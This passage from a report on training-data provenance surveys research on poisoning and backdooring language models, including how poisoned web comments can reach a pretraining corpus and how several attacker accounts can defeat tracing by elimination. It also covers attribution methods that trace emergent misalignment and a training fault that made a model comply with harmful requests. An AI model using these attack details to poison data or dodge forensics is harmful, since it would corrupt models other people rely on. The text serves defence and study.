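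More complex behaviour seems harder to plant in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports tests on a four-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. When poison made up 0.01% of the data (about 10 million tokens), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training. This test used over 20 times as much poison as the gibberish experiments and had a much weaker effect, but the result comes from a single training run.

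The number of poisoned examples required also differs in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to give a small model a backdoor that made it secretly use a software tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Adding clean examples helped to hide the backdoor rather than protect the model, because without enough of them the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent.

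### When the count matters more than the share

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help to explain when this pattern should hold. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a model small enough to solve exactly, with a single artificial neuron. The attacker controls a fraction *π* of one class of training examples and adds a trigger of strength *α* to them. A stronger trigger is easier to learn but also easier for people to notice. If the model can use only fixed features of its input, the strength needed for a successful attack is

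*α* ∝ 1/√*π*

If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, it can develop a detector for the trigger, and the requirement becomes

*α* ∝ 1/∜*π*

If an attacker's share of the data fell to a hundredth of what it was, the attacker would need a trigger ten times stronger in the first case but only about three times stronger in the second. In both cases, performance on clean inputs drops in proportion to *π*², so a small attack barely shows up in ordinary tests.

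Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count, but it explains only part of the pattern. Their equations use the share of poisoned data, not the number of examples, and a trigger of fixed strength still needs a minimum share. The theory therefore explains why a tiny share can be enough, but not why the required number would stay the same as the dataset grows.

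The share clearly matters for attacks that aim to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted data, *ε*, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The results roughly followed

Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ

where *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If the corpus doubles and the amount of poison stays the same, *ε* halves and the damage shrinks by a factor of 2ᵃ. In a simple theory *a* would be 2, because a well-trained model is near the minimum of its loss, where small changes have little effect. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show that this can happen when rare examples carry much of the information, since a training method that limits the influence of unusual examples to keep out poison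 also loses some of what the clean ones teach.

Marlow77's comment fits neither case well, because it has no trigger and targets one belief instead of the model's general quality. Clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so extra clean data does little to counteract what the model has learned about the trigger. But every page that warns about botulism contradicts the garlic advice, so an attacker might need more comments as the number of correct pages grows. The backdoor experiments cannot show whether this is true.

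### Comments under ordinary pages

Until recently, it was unclear how often a comment like marlow77's would get into a training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this from 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release. To avoid posting harmful comments on real sites, they substituted them for existing comments in saved copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for an OLMo corpus.

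| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% |
| All three | about 0.13% |

The last figure is the product of the other three (the paper's introduction rounds it to 0.15%). By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus. At the unrounded rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, and the attacker wouldn't need to know which pages the developer had crawled.

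The 3.4% figure counts pages where the team detected comments. Some of those sites require an account or have moderators, so the true chance of success is probably lower. But the filters gave little protection against the planted comments. Pages with them passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

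An investigator can use the same figures to estimate how many comments an attacker posted. A comment on a crawled page has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus, so if forty of marlow77's comments are found there, marlow77 may have posted around a thousand. The other 960 would be in the raw crawl and could reveal more accounts and sites, but only if someone had kept it.

To measure the effect on models, the team trained five of them, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models became more likely to favour the chosen company. After the team fine-tuned them on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The effect might fade even more in commercial models, which are far larger, but nobody can be sure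 from five small models. The poison was a fixed share of the training data, so the tests do not show whether a fixed number of comments would work on a larger model.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The garlic advice could therefore survive in new words, without marlow77's name or any phrase that an investigator could find with an exact search.

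Every record for the recipe page could be correct, so a developer who wants to treat the comment differently needs a record of which passages strangers wrote. The developer could then filter the comments more strictly or exclude them. Excluding them all would stop marlow77, but it would also remove the reply from the reader who said garlic in oil belongs in the fridge.

### Screening groups of records before training

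Provenance can also help a developer find poison that nobody has reported. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed sorting training data into groups that share an origin, such as an account or a device. For each group, the developer trains one model with the group and another without it, then tests both on a small set of trusted data. If the model trained without the group does better, the developer removes that group from the training data.

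Testing records in groups makes the effect of poison easier to see than testing them individually, and the developer retrains once per group instead of once per record. *Homeopathic Learning*, a 2026 paper by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, gives another reason not to judge records individually. A set of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own could create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was the relevant feature.

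Baracaldo and colleagues also showed how provenance can help when no data is trustworthy. In their example, removing the poison from the training data seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data contained poison from the same source. Accuracy rose to 93% when they removed that source from the test data too, which requires a record of where each item came from.

The method had mixed results on simple classifiers. With 20% of devices compromised, it raised accuracy from 62% to 73%, while perfect removal would have given 93%. With 10% compromised, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%, probably because it removed good data.

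Testing whether accuracy improves when a model is retrained without a group of data would be much less useful against a backdoor in a language model. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean data, so removing the poisoned group might not improve it. Retraining a large model for every account on the web is also infeasible. A developer could use small models and a few broad groups, such as comments from new accounts, but small models might not learn the same bad behaviour.

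### Tracing an attack afterwards

Finding poison is easier once the attack has worked, because the investigator has an example of the bad behaviour. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, start with one input that the model got wrong and the full training set. Their method then works by elimination:

1. Sort the training examples into clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters.
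2. Approximately unlearn one cluster.
3. If the model still makes the mistake, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more can be cleared.

Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, the method found 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and over 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. An older method that scores examples one at a time stayed below 69% on both measures in a small image test. The next section covers such methods for language models.

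Forensics identifies the bad records but not the people behind them. As Shan and colleagues point out, an investigator also needs provenance logs to link the records to an unreliable supplier or a breached server.

Missing 3.2% of the poison may not matter in a small attack. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the investigator found 96.8% of them, 16 would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker planted 10,000, the remaining 320 would be enough to recreate the backdoor when the developer retrained the model. These estimates are rough because the 96.8% recall figure comes from classifiers, not language models.

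Attackers who use several accounts can defeat tracing by elimination. Suppose marlow77 and a second account both posted the garlic advice. If the investigator removes only marlow77's comments, the model still gives the advice because of the other account, so marlow77 appears innocent. The second account appears innocent for the same reason. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) show in *UTrace* that even exact unlearning can fail completely when two contributors supply the same poison. Their tool instead compares how training on each contributor's most relevant examples would change the model with how training on the bad output would change it, so one guilty account does not hide another.

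*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for models that many participants train together without sharing their data. The 2024 version also notes that Shan and colleagues' method works less well when the training data is unbalanced. A web corpus is very unbalanced, with far more text on some subjects than others.

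Simple grouping would be a sensible first step with marlow77's comments. Suppose an investigator finds forty comments with the dangerous advice. The table shows what different groupings might reveal.

| Group by | Possible finding | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Marlow77 wrote 25 of them | The attacker may own the other accounts too |
| Website | They are on 30 sites, none with moderators | The sites' owners may have done nothing wrong |
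| Date | 36 first appear in the March crawl | A popular video may have spread the tip that month |
| Wording | All forty share an odd phrase | Readers copy tips from each other |

No single grouping proves an attack, but 36 comments with the same odd phrase in one month would be hard to explain without one. The date is especially useful because an attacker can't easily fake it in someone else's archive. If a comment is missing from February's copy of the page but present in March's, someone posted it between the times the two copies were made.

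Once the investigator has confirmed a few bad comments, they can use them to find more. *SAGE* (2026) describes a way to clean a dataset by comparing its records with a small set that someone has verified as clean or poisoned. The developer could then use a record-level tool such as OriginBlame to remove the records that match poisoned ones.

False accusations are a serious risk throughout, and Rose and colleagues warn that they can have legal consequences for innocent contributors. Naming the person who posted a comment would require much stronger evidence from a poison-tracing score than removing the comment from a corpus.

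### Advice from security agencies

Governments have started to recommend provenance records as a security measure. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its advice for organizations that use AI includes:

- recording where data comes from and the path it follows through an AI system
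- keeping those records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite
- using hashes to detect tampering during storage and transfer
- having whoever revises a dataset sign the new version
- checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and signing it on arrival.

The NSA's ledger approach is the most useful of these for an investigation. If someone breached a server and altered Kitchen Pages, the ledger would show when the data changed and make it hard for any one person to hide the change. It would also record each later edit as a new entry, preserving the links that OriginBlame loses when a developer edits a record.

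The advice is harder to follow for a web corpus. It recommends authoritative sources "to the extent possible", but most web pages don't come from one. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data, but a supplier who had never heard of marlow77 could honestly sign such a certificate.

The NSA and its partners followed this with guidance on the wider AI supply chain in March 2026. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* lists data poisoning among the risks the guidance covers. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, buyers should use the guidance to decide what to ask and require of AI suppliers. A good question about training data would be whether the supplier could find and remove every record from a given account, and how long that would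 take.

### Does a public list of sources help attackers?

The attack through expired domains depends on a published list, because the attacker has to know which addresses people will download from. If the list were secret, the attacker would largely have to guess.

But hashes stop the same attack even when the list is public, and keeping the list secret would do little against poisoned comments. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study doesn't know which pages the developer crawled, and posts on many pages. The EU requires a list of the largest domains in a corpus, but an attacker would have guessed most of those sites anyway.

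Secrecy also hinders defenders. If marlow77's account turned out to be part of a campaign on thirty recipe sites, anyone with a public list could check whether a dataset included those sites. If the list were secret, they would have to rely on the developer to check. Carlini and colleagues, who demonstrated the danger of published lists, still argue for more transparency. They propose a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates. With such a log, someone would notice if a compromised maintainer gave different people different versions of a dataset.

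Details about future collection are more sensitive than a list of past sources. The Wikipedia attack worked because the snapshot times were predictable, and investigators don't need to know when the next crawl will happen. A developer could publish the addresses and hashes after collecting the data and keep the schedule private. It might also share some details only with regulators, such as which small sources it repeats most often in training, since a few bad documents there would have more influence than the same number elsewhere.

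## How can a model's behaviour be traced to training examples?

An investigator can start from a model's bad output and work back to the training data, as Shan and colleagues did with poisoned classifiers. The same approach applies to faults that nobody planted. It depends on asking how the model would behave if a given example had been absent from its training data.

A developer could directly measure how a training example affects a model's behaviour by retraining the model without it, but they would need a separate training run for every example they check. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the result of retraining.

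### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Training adjusts a model's parameters, *θ*, to minimize its average loss on *n* examples. Suppose a developer adds a small extra amount, *ε*, of the loss on example *z*. The effect follows in three steps:

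1. At the original minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. (A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes.) The extra weight on *z* adds a gradient of *ε*∇L(*z*), so the parameters have to move to reach a new minimum.
2. The distance they move depends on how sharply the average loss curves. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of second derivatives that measures this curvature. A small move Δ*θ* changes the gradient of the average loss by *H*Δ*θ*. At the new minimum, *H*Δ*θ* + *ε*∇L(*z*) ≈ 0, so Δ*θ* ≈ −*εH*⁻¹∇L(*z*).
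3. A measured behaviour *f*, such as the probability of a dangerous answer, changes by about ∇*f*ᵀΔ*θ*.

Dividing by *ε* gives the influence of *z* on *f*:

influence ≈ −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇L(*z*) describes how the parameters affect the loss on *z*, and ∇*f* describes how they affect the behaviour. The ᵀ means that ∇*f* is transposed (written as a row) so that it can multiply a column. The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, allows larger parameter changes in directions that the other examples constrain only weakly. If the influence is positive, extra weight on *z* increases the behaviour. Removing *z* takes away a weight of 1/*n*, so the estimated change in the behaviour is the influence divided by −*n*.

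Suppose a model's only parameter, *θ*, is its answer to how many days garlic in oil keeps. Four pages give 2, 3, 3 and 4 days, and marlow77's comment gives 88. If the loss on an example that gives *z* days is half the squared error, ½(*θ* − *z*)², training sets *θ* to the average, 20 days. The behaviour *f* is the answer itself, so ∇*f* = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so *H* = 1. For marlow77's comment, ∇L is 20 − 88 = −68, and the influence is 68.

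Removing the comment should therefore lower the answer by about 68/5 = 13.6 days, to 6.4 days. Retraining on the other four pages gives 3 days, a fall of 17. The estimate is too small because removing one example in five is a large change. With a million examples, the error would be about one part in a million.

### Approximations for large models

A model with seven billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with much smaller matrices. A cruder shortcut leaves the Hessian out, so the score depends only on how closely two gradients align. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as mixed.

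*Concept-TRAK* (2025) explains that each new question normally requires recomputing the gradient of every training example. The TRAK method uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which a developer can store and reuse. Many studies cover only LoRA fine-tuning, because its gradients are much shorter.

Even a good approximation of the formula may not match reality, because the formula assumes that training reached a minimum, and large models usually stop training before that. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting examples.

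### Comparing internal representations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that parameter gradients are noisy because one example's effect is spread across billions of parameters. Their method, RepT, instead uses the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers each layer computes for each token.

RepT builds a signature for each training example from two parts. The first is the representation of the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the prompt. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how that representation would have to change for the model to begin the response in the training example. RepT builds the same kind of signature for the bad output and ranks the training examples by how similar their signatures are to that of the bad output.

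To test RepT, Li and colleagues planted bad examples in fine-tuning data for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows the share of each method's 100 top-ranked examples that were planted. The ranges cover the three models, and "best rival" means the best other method for each model.

| Planted examples | Share of dataset | RepT | Best rival | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
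| Harmful answers | 5% | 98–100% | 43–56% | 6–23% |
| A backdoor with the trigger "TY" | 5% | 100% | 5–10% | 3–5% |
| Silver given sodium's symbol, Na | 10% | 94–98% | 39–53% | 35–43% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 10% | 88–92% | 34–45% | 28–39% |

The false statements about silver are the closest to marlow77's comment. RepT can also score individual tokens, and in one example it highlighted the word "Na" in the training text. This could help an investigator separate marlow77's sentence from the rest of the recipe page. On one seven-billion-parameter model, RepT took 0.37 hours and influence functions took 20 hours.

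These results are impressive, but the tests were fairly easy. Every backdoored prompt began with "TY", so an investigator who knew the trigger could have found them all with a text search. Li and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient-based methods, not with a text search or a classifier for harmful content. They also did not retrain the models without the flagged examples, so the tests show that RepT can recognize planted data, but not how much each example contributed to the behaviour.

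### Concepts and probes

An attribution method that starts from one bad answer can trace the wrong features of that answer. Kowal and colleagues describe a model that responded to a question about revenge with violent advice, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions attributed the response to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

Concept Influence measures the influence of training examples on a concept instead of a particular answer. A concept is a direction, *v*, in the model's representations. Researchers can find one with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those representations. The behaviour *f* in the influence formula then becomes *v* · *a*, which measures how far the representation *a* points in that direction. For the revenge question, Concept Influence identified training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

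Two faster methods approximate this calculation. Projection Difference measures how much further along *v* the training answer lies than the answer the model would have given anyway:

*v* · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)]

Vector Filter uses only the first term, so it doesn't need to generate the model's answers. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. These times exclude the inverse Hessian, which the two slower methods also need.

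Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used four datasets, each half good and half bad. After ranking the examples, they removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had another AI model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, although in the abstract they describe it as only comparable to influence functions. Vector Filter sometimes failed on flawed maths solutions, which don't resemble the evil behaviour they cause.

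They also tried real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Training on all the English ones raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low, so the test provides little evidence about serious misbehaviour.

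*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a stronger test because the fault it studied arose by accident. The fault appeared during DPO, a stage of OLMo 2's training that uses pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. The model refused certain harmful requests before this stage, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

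The researchers built a probe from 150 such requests by subtracting the representation of the earlier model's refusal from that of the later model's harmful answer. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched the probe. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Many of these pairs seemed to be mislabelled, with the harmful answer accepted and the refusal rejected. Swapping the labels reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance.

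Once the probe existed, ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge. The gradient method and the AI judge did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to explain why a training example affects a model's behaviour. They fit a simple equation that predicts the model's refusals from 75 internal features, then measure how each of 200 fine-tuning examples changes the equation. On one set of harmful prompts, the equation predicted refusals with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome, so explanations based on it can only be rough.

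### Are all bad examples equally harmful?

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether some training examples cause more emergent misalignment than others. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice on cars and education. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, and another AI model judged the answers. After training on the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

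Researchers measured influence by subtracting the gradient of the aligned answers from that of the misaligned ones, so that features common to all answers would largely cancel. They then removed a fifth of the training data, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45% |
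| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the safety classifier WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Influence scores contain information that a good harmfulness classifier misses. On a mixture of good and bad advice, the classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, while EK-FAC influence scores were clearly less accurate. Yet filtering with EK-FAC reduced misalignment at least as well. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what distinguished the influential examples. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing data by those traits worked less well than using influence scores.

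Removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left 40% of answers misaligned, and training on just 5% of the examples could produce as much misalignment as training on all of them. A safety team that knows a dataset causes this problem should therefore remove the whole dataset, not just the examples with the highest scores.

The scores also transfer poorly between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75–0.85. Across different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3–0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. A developer who fine-tunes a different model on the same data would have to recalculate the scores.

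### A model that names its sources

Pang and colleagues distinguish methods that infer a source after training from methods that embed markers beforehand. DebugLM (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) embeds markers by teaching a model to name the dataset behind its answer.

The developer gives each dataset a tag and trains the model on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary prompt and answer. The other has a special debug token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training loss combines the two:

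L = L(ordinary) + *β* L(debug)

where *β* controls how much the tags matter. Users see normal answers, while a developer who adds the debug token also gets a tag. The developer can also put a dataset's tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset, which worked nearly every time in the tests.

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on four datasets, then used reinforcement learning on a fifth. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the correct tag about 96% of the time. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier, trained only to recognize the datasets, did slightly better, at about 98%. DebugLM had the advantage when answers were a single letter, because methods that compare text had almost nothing to compare.

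The classifier's success shows that a correct tag is weak evidence of which dataset an answer was learned from. The datasets covered very different subjects, including fictional authors, medical questions and hazardous science, so a model could identify the right one from the subject alone. The researchers counted a tag as correct if it matched the dataset the question came from, and did not test whether removing a dataset changed the answers. If a model had learned marlow77's advice during pretraining, before there were any tags, DebugLM might still output the Kitchen Pages tag because the question was about food.

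A tag is therefore a good lead for an investigator but not evidence of cause. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could also train a model to give false tags. Adding the method to a finished model requires further training, and nobody knows whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods can trace the same behaviour to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods across seven base models and five tasks. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, internal representations, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. The study tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy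 was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on text embeddings.

A method that needs little compute is therefore a poor way to shortlist data for a compute-intensive method from another family. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over a poisoned dataset, the parties should agree on a method before anyone sees the scores.

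Benchmark results do not show which method is best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. It also finds that redundant and distracting documents make attribution less accurate. Marlow77's forty comments would cause this problem because they all give the same advice.

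High-scoring documents may also look unrelated to the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data and found that the top examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar gap for facts, which narrows in larger models. An investigator might find general pages about preserving food ranked above the comment that gives the garlic advice.

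### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data. It writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in this setting with a tool called BehaviorTrace.

Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of fine-tuning introduced the link, and bonus rewards for some early rollouts then reinforced it. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts weakened the behaviour, while removing randomly chosen rollouts had no effect. Attribution methods therefore had a real cause to find.

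The methods found the training steps where the model learned, rather than the rollouts that taught it the behaviour. They identified the boosted rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, without using any information about the behaviour, did at least as well in two of three runs. This happened because the bonuses had created differences in reward, and only steps with such differences changed the model.

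Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts and corrected for their fluency. The method's AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs (0.5 is chance). Repeating the second test with new rollouts from the same model lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, no longer clearly above chance. These tests covered only one small model and one planted word, but they are good reason to distrust any attribution result from a single run. Gradients for the "QZXBT" tokens alone gave a more consistent signal, which suggests that scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole answers.

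Nautiyal had to generate new rollouts because the training logs contained only hashes of the originals. Developers who want to investigate how reinforcement learning changed a model's behaviour should keep each rollout's text, reward and training step.

### Large corpora and diffuse effects

Most of these tests used thousands of fine-tuning examples, while a pretraining corpus can have billions of documents. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring a billion documents on the same equipment would take 37 years with influence functions and nearly two years with Vector Filter. A developer could divide the work among many machines or search only a sample.

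In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that could switch emergent misalignment on or off. They then searched a sample of one million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for those most closely related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. As Nautiyal points out, this is a correlation. Showing that the stories cause misalignment would require training a model without them.

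Many behaviours may not come from a small set of training examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that on most behaviours, none of the standard attribution methods beat removing documents at random. One behaviour was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents did not make the phrase less common. The same methods worked when the researchers had planted the bad data themselves, so success on planted examples is poor evidence that a method will work on ordinary behaviours.

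### From records to suppliers

If a behaviour comes from many examples that each have a weak influence, adding up their influence scores by source may reveal a pattern that no single record shows. To a first approximation, the influence of a group is the sum of its members' influences.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a cooking chatbot on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from three suppliers, and the chatbot often gives unsafe advice about storing food. An investigator estimates how many percentage points each pair adds to the rate of unsafe answers.

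| Supplier | Pairs | Highest single score | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen Pages | 6,000 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.0005 |
| A content agency | 1,000 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| A cookery forum | 3,000 | 0.10 | −6 | −0.002 |

A list of individual records would start with a Kitchen Pages pair based on marlow77's comment, and the investigator might delete that pair and stop there. The totals point to the content agency instead, although none of its pairs stands out. The averages show that its total isn't high just because it supplied more data.

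Summing also reduces random error relative to the score. If each score were off by about 0.05 points, the error would be larger than the agency's typical score of 0.02. But independent errors partly cancel when added, so the agency's total of 20 points, the sum of 1,000 scores, would be off by only about 1.6 points (0.05 × √1,000).

Adding scores does not cancel systematic errors. Li and colleagues found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients, so some methods could give inflated scores to a supplier of short answers. Adding scores also ignores interactions between examples, which matter more as the group gets larger. Before blaming the agency, the investigator should retrain the model without the agency's pairs and compare it with a model retrained without 1,000 randomly chosen pairs.

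Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2's DPO data, which contains answers written by 20 AI models. The probe identified four of those models as the worst sources. Removing their data and retraining reduced harmful answers by 84%, more than removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs had. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because removing the four models' data probably removed more pairs. If the 20 models contributed equally, those four would account for at least a fifth of the data, or about 76,000 pairs. But the developer can easily apply the result next time by not using those four models to write training data.

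All of this requires provenance metadata. If the cooking company had merged its suppliers' files without labels, the investigator would have 10,000 scores and no way to group them by supplier. The labels must also be correct. If two suppliers sent the same pair and deduplication kept only one copy, its whole score would go to whichever supplier's label survived. And if the agency had bought its pairs from someone else, the investigator would need a lineage record to find out who wrote them.

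## Can provenance locate the sources of dangerous capabilities and illegal content?

Attribution methods start from a model's bad behaviour, so they help only after someone has trained a model on the data that caused it, but developers need to find child abuse images and weapons research before training. How much a provenance record helps depends on how recognizable the material is. Child-protection organizations keep lists of known illegal images, but a hazardous fact in a virology paper looks much like the science around it. Text written by an AI model can pass on a trait to another model trained on it, even if nobody could detect that trait by reading the text.

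### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to 404 Media, the study found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it at once.

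The researchers searched for abuse images without looking at them. Stanford's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which computes an image's fingerprint and compares it with a database of known abuse images. They also used classifiers and searched for images similar to those they had already found, which can uncover images that are not in any database.

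Stored hashes made the clean-up possible. LAION (2024) had computed a hash of every image in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed how attackers could replace the images at expired addresses. To find illegal images, it compared these hashes with 16.2 million from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with 3,114 from Thiel. It then removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

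The two organizations' lists matched at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's much shorter list. One likely reason is that some of Thiel's methods could recognize resized copies, which ordinary hashes miss. Web addresses were almost useless for finding the images, since LAION reports just one match with the Internet Watch Foundation's hashes of known addresses. This may be because such organizations get the pages taken down and the images reappear elsewhere.

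LAION's upper bound of 2,236 can only apply to images that these groups already knew about. The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, also leaves out about 65 million entries that a classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe and keyword filters marked as suspicious.

A later problem with the same dataset was harder to detect automatically. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal children's private information. The pictures were legal, so hash lists of abuse images could not have caught them. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of the links but removed every match.

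### Why old copies stayed in use

Withdrawing LAION-5B did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Stanford notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people from sharing it, when no central authority hosts the images. LAION posted a notice on its website urging users to delete their copies or remove suspect links, but anyone who missed the notice may not have known to act.

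Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version, took eight months. Users can now compare an old copy with it and delete every entry that is missing from the new list. Tens of millions of entries are missing, nearly all of them legal, so nobody can tell which ones led to abuse images. A public list of the 2,236 links would have been a directory of child abuse images, but in the case of marlow77's comments, a public list of deleted pages would help investigators.

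The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the old data "where feasible". PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that Runway had only recently removed one of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. That was about eight months after the study, and people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

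LAION complains that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist a day before publication, and argues that researchers should warn a dataset's maintainers first. Earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner, but it would not have reached the dataset's users. Re-LAION-5B partly fixes this, because people have to give their affiliation before downloading it. If researchers find more illegal images, LAION could warn those users directly, though not anyone they have shared the dataset with.

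### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

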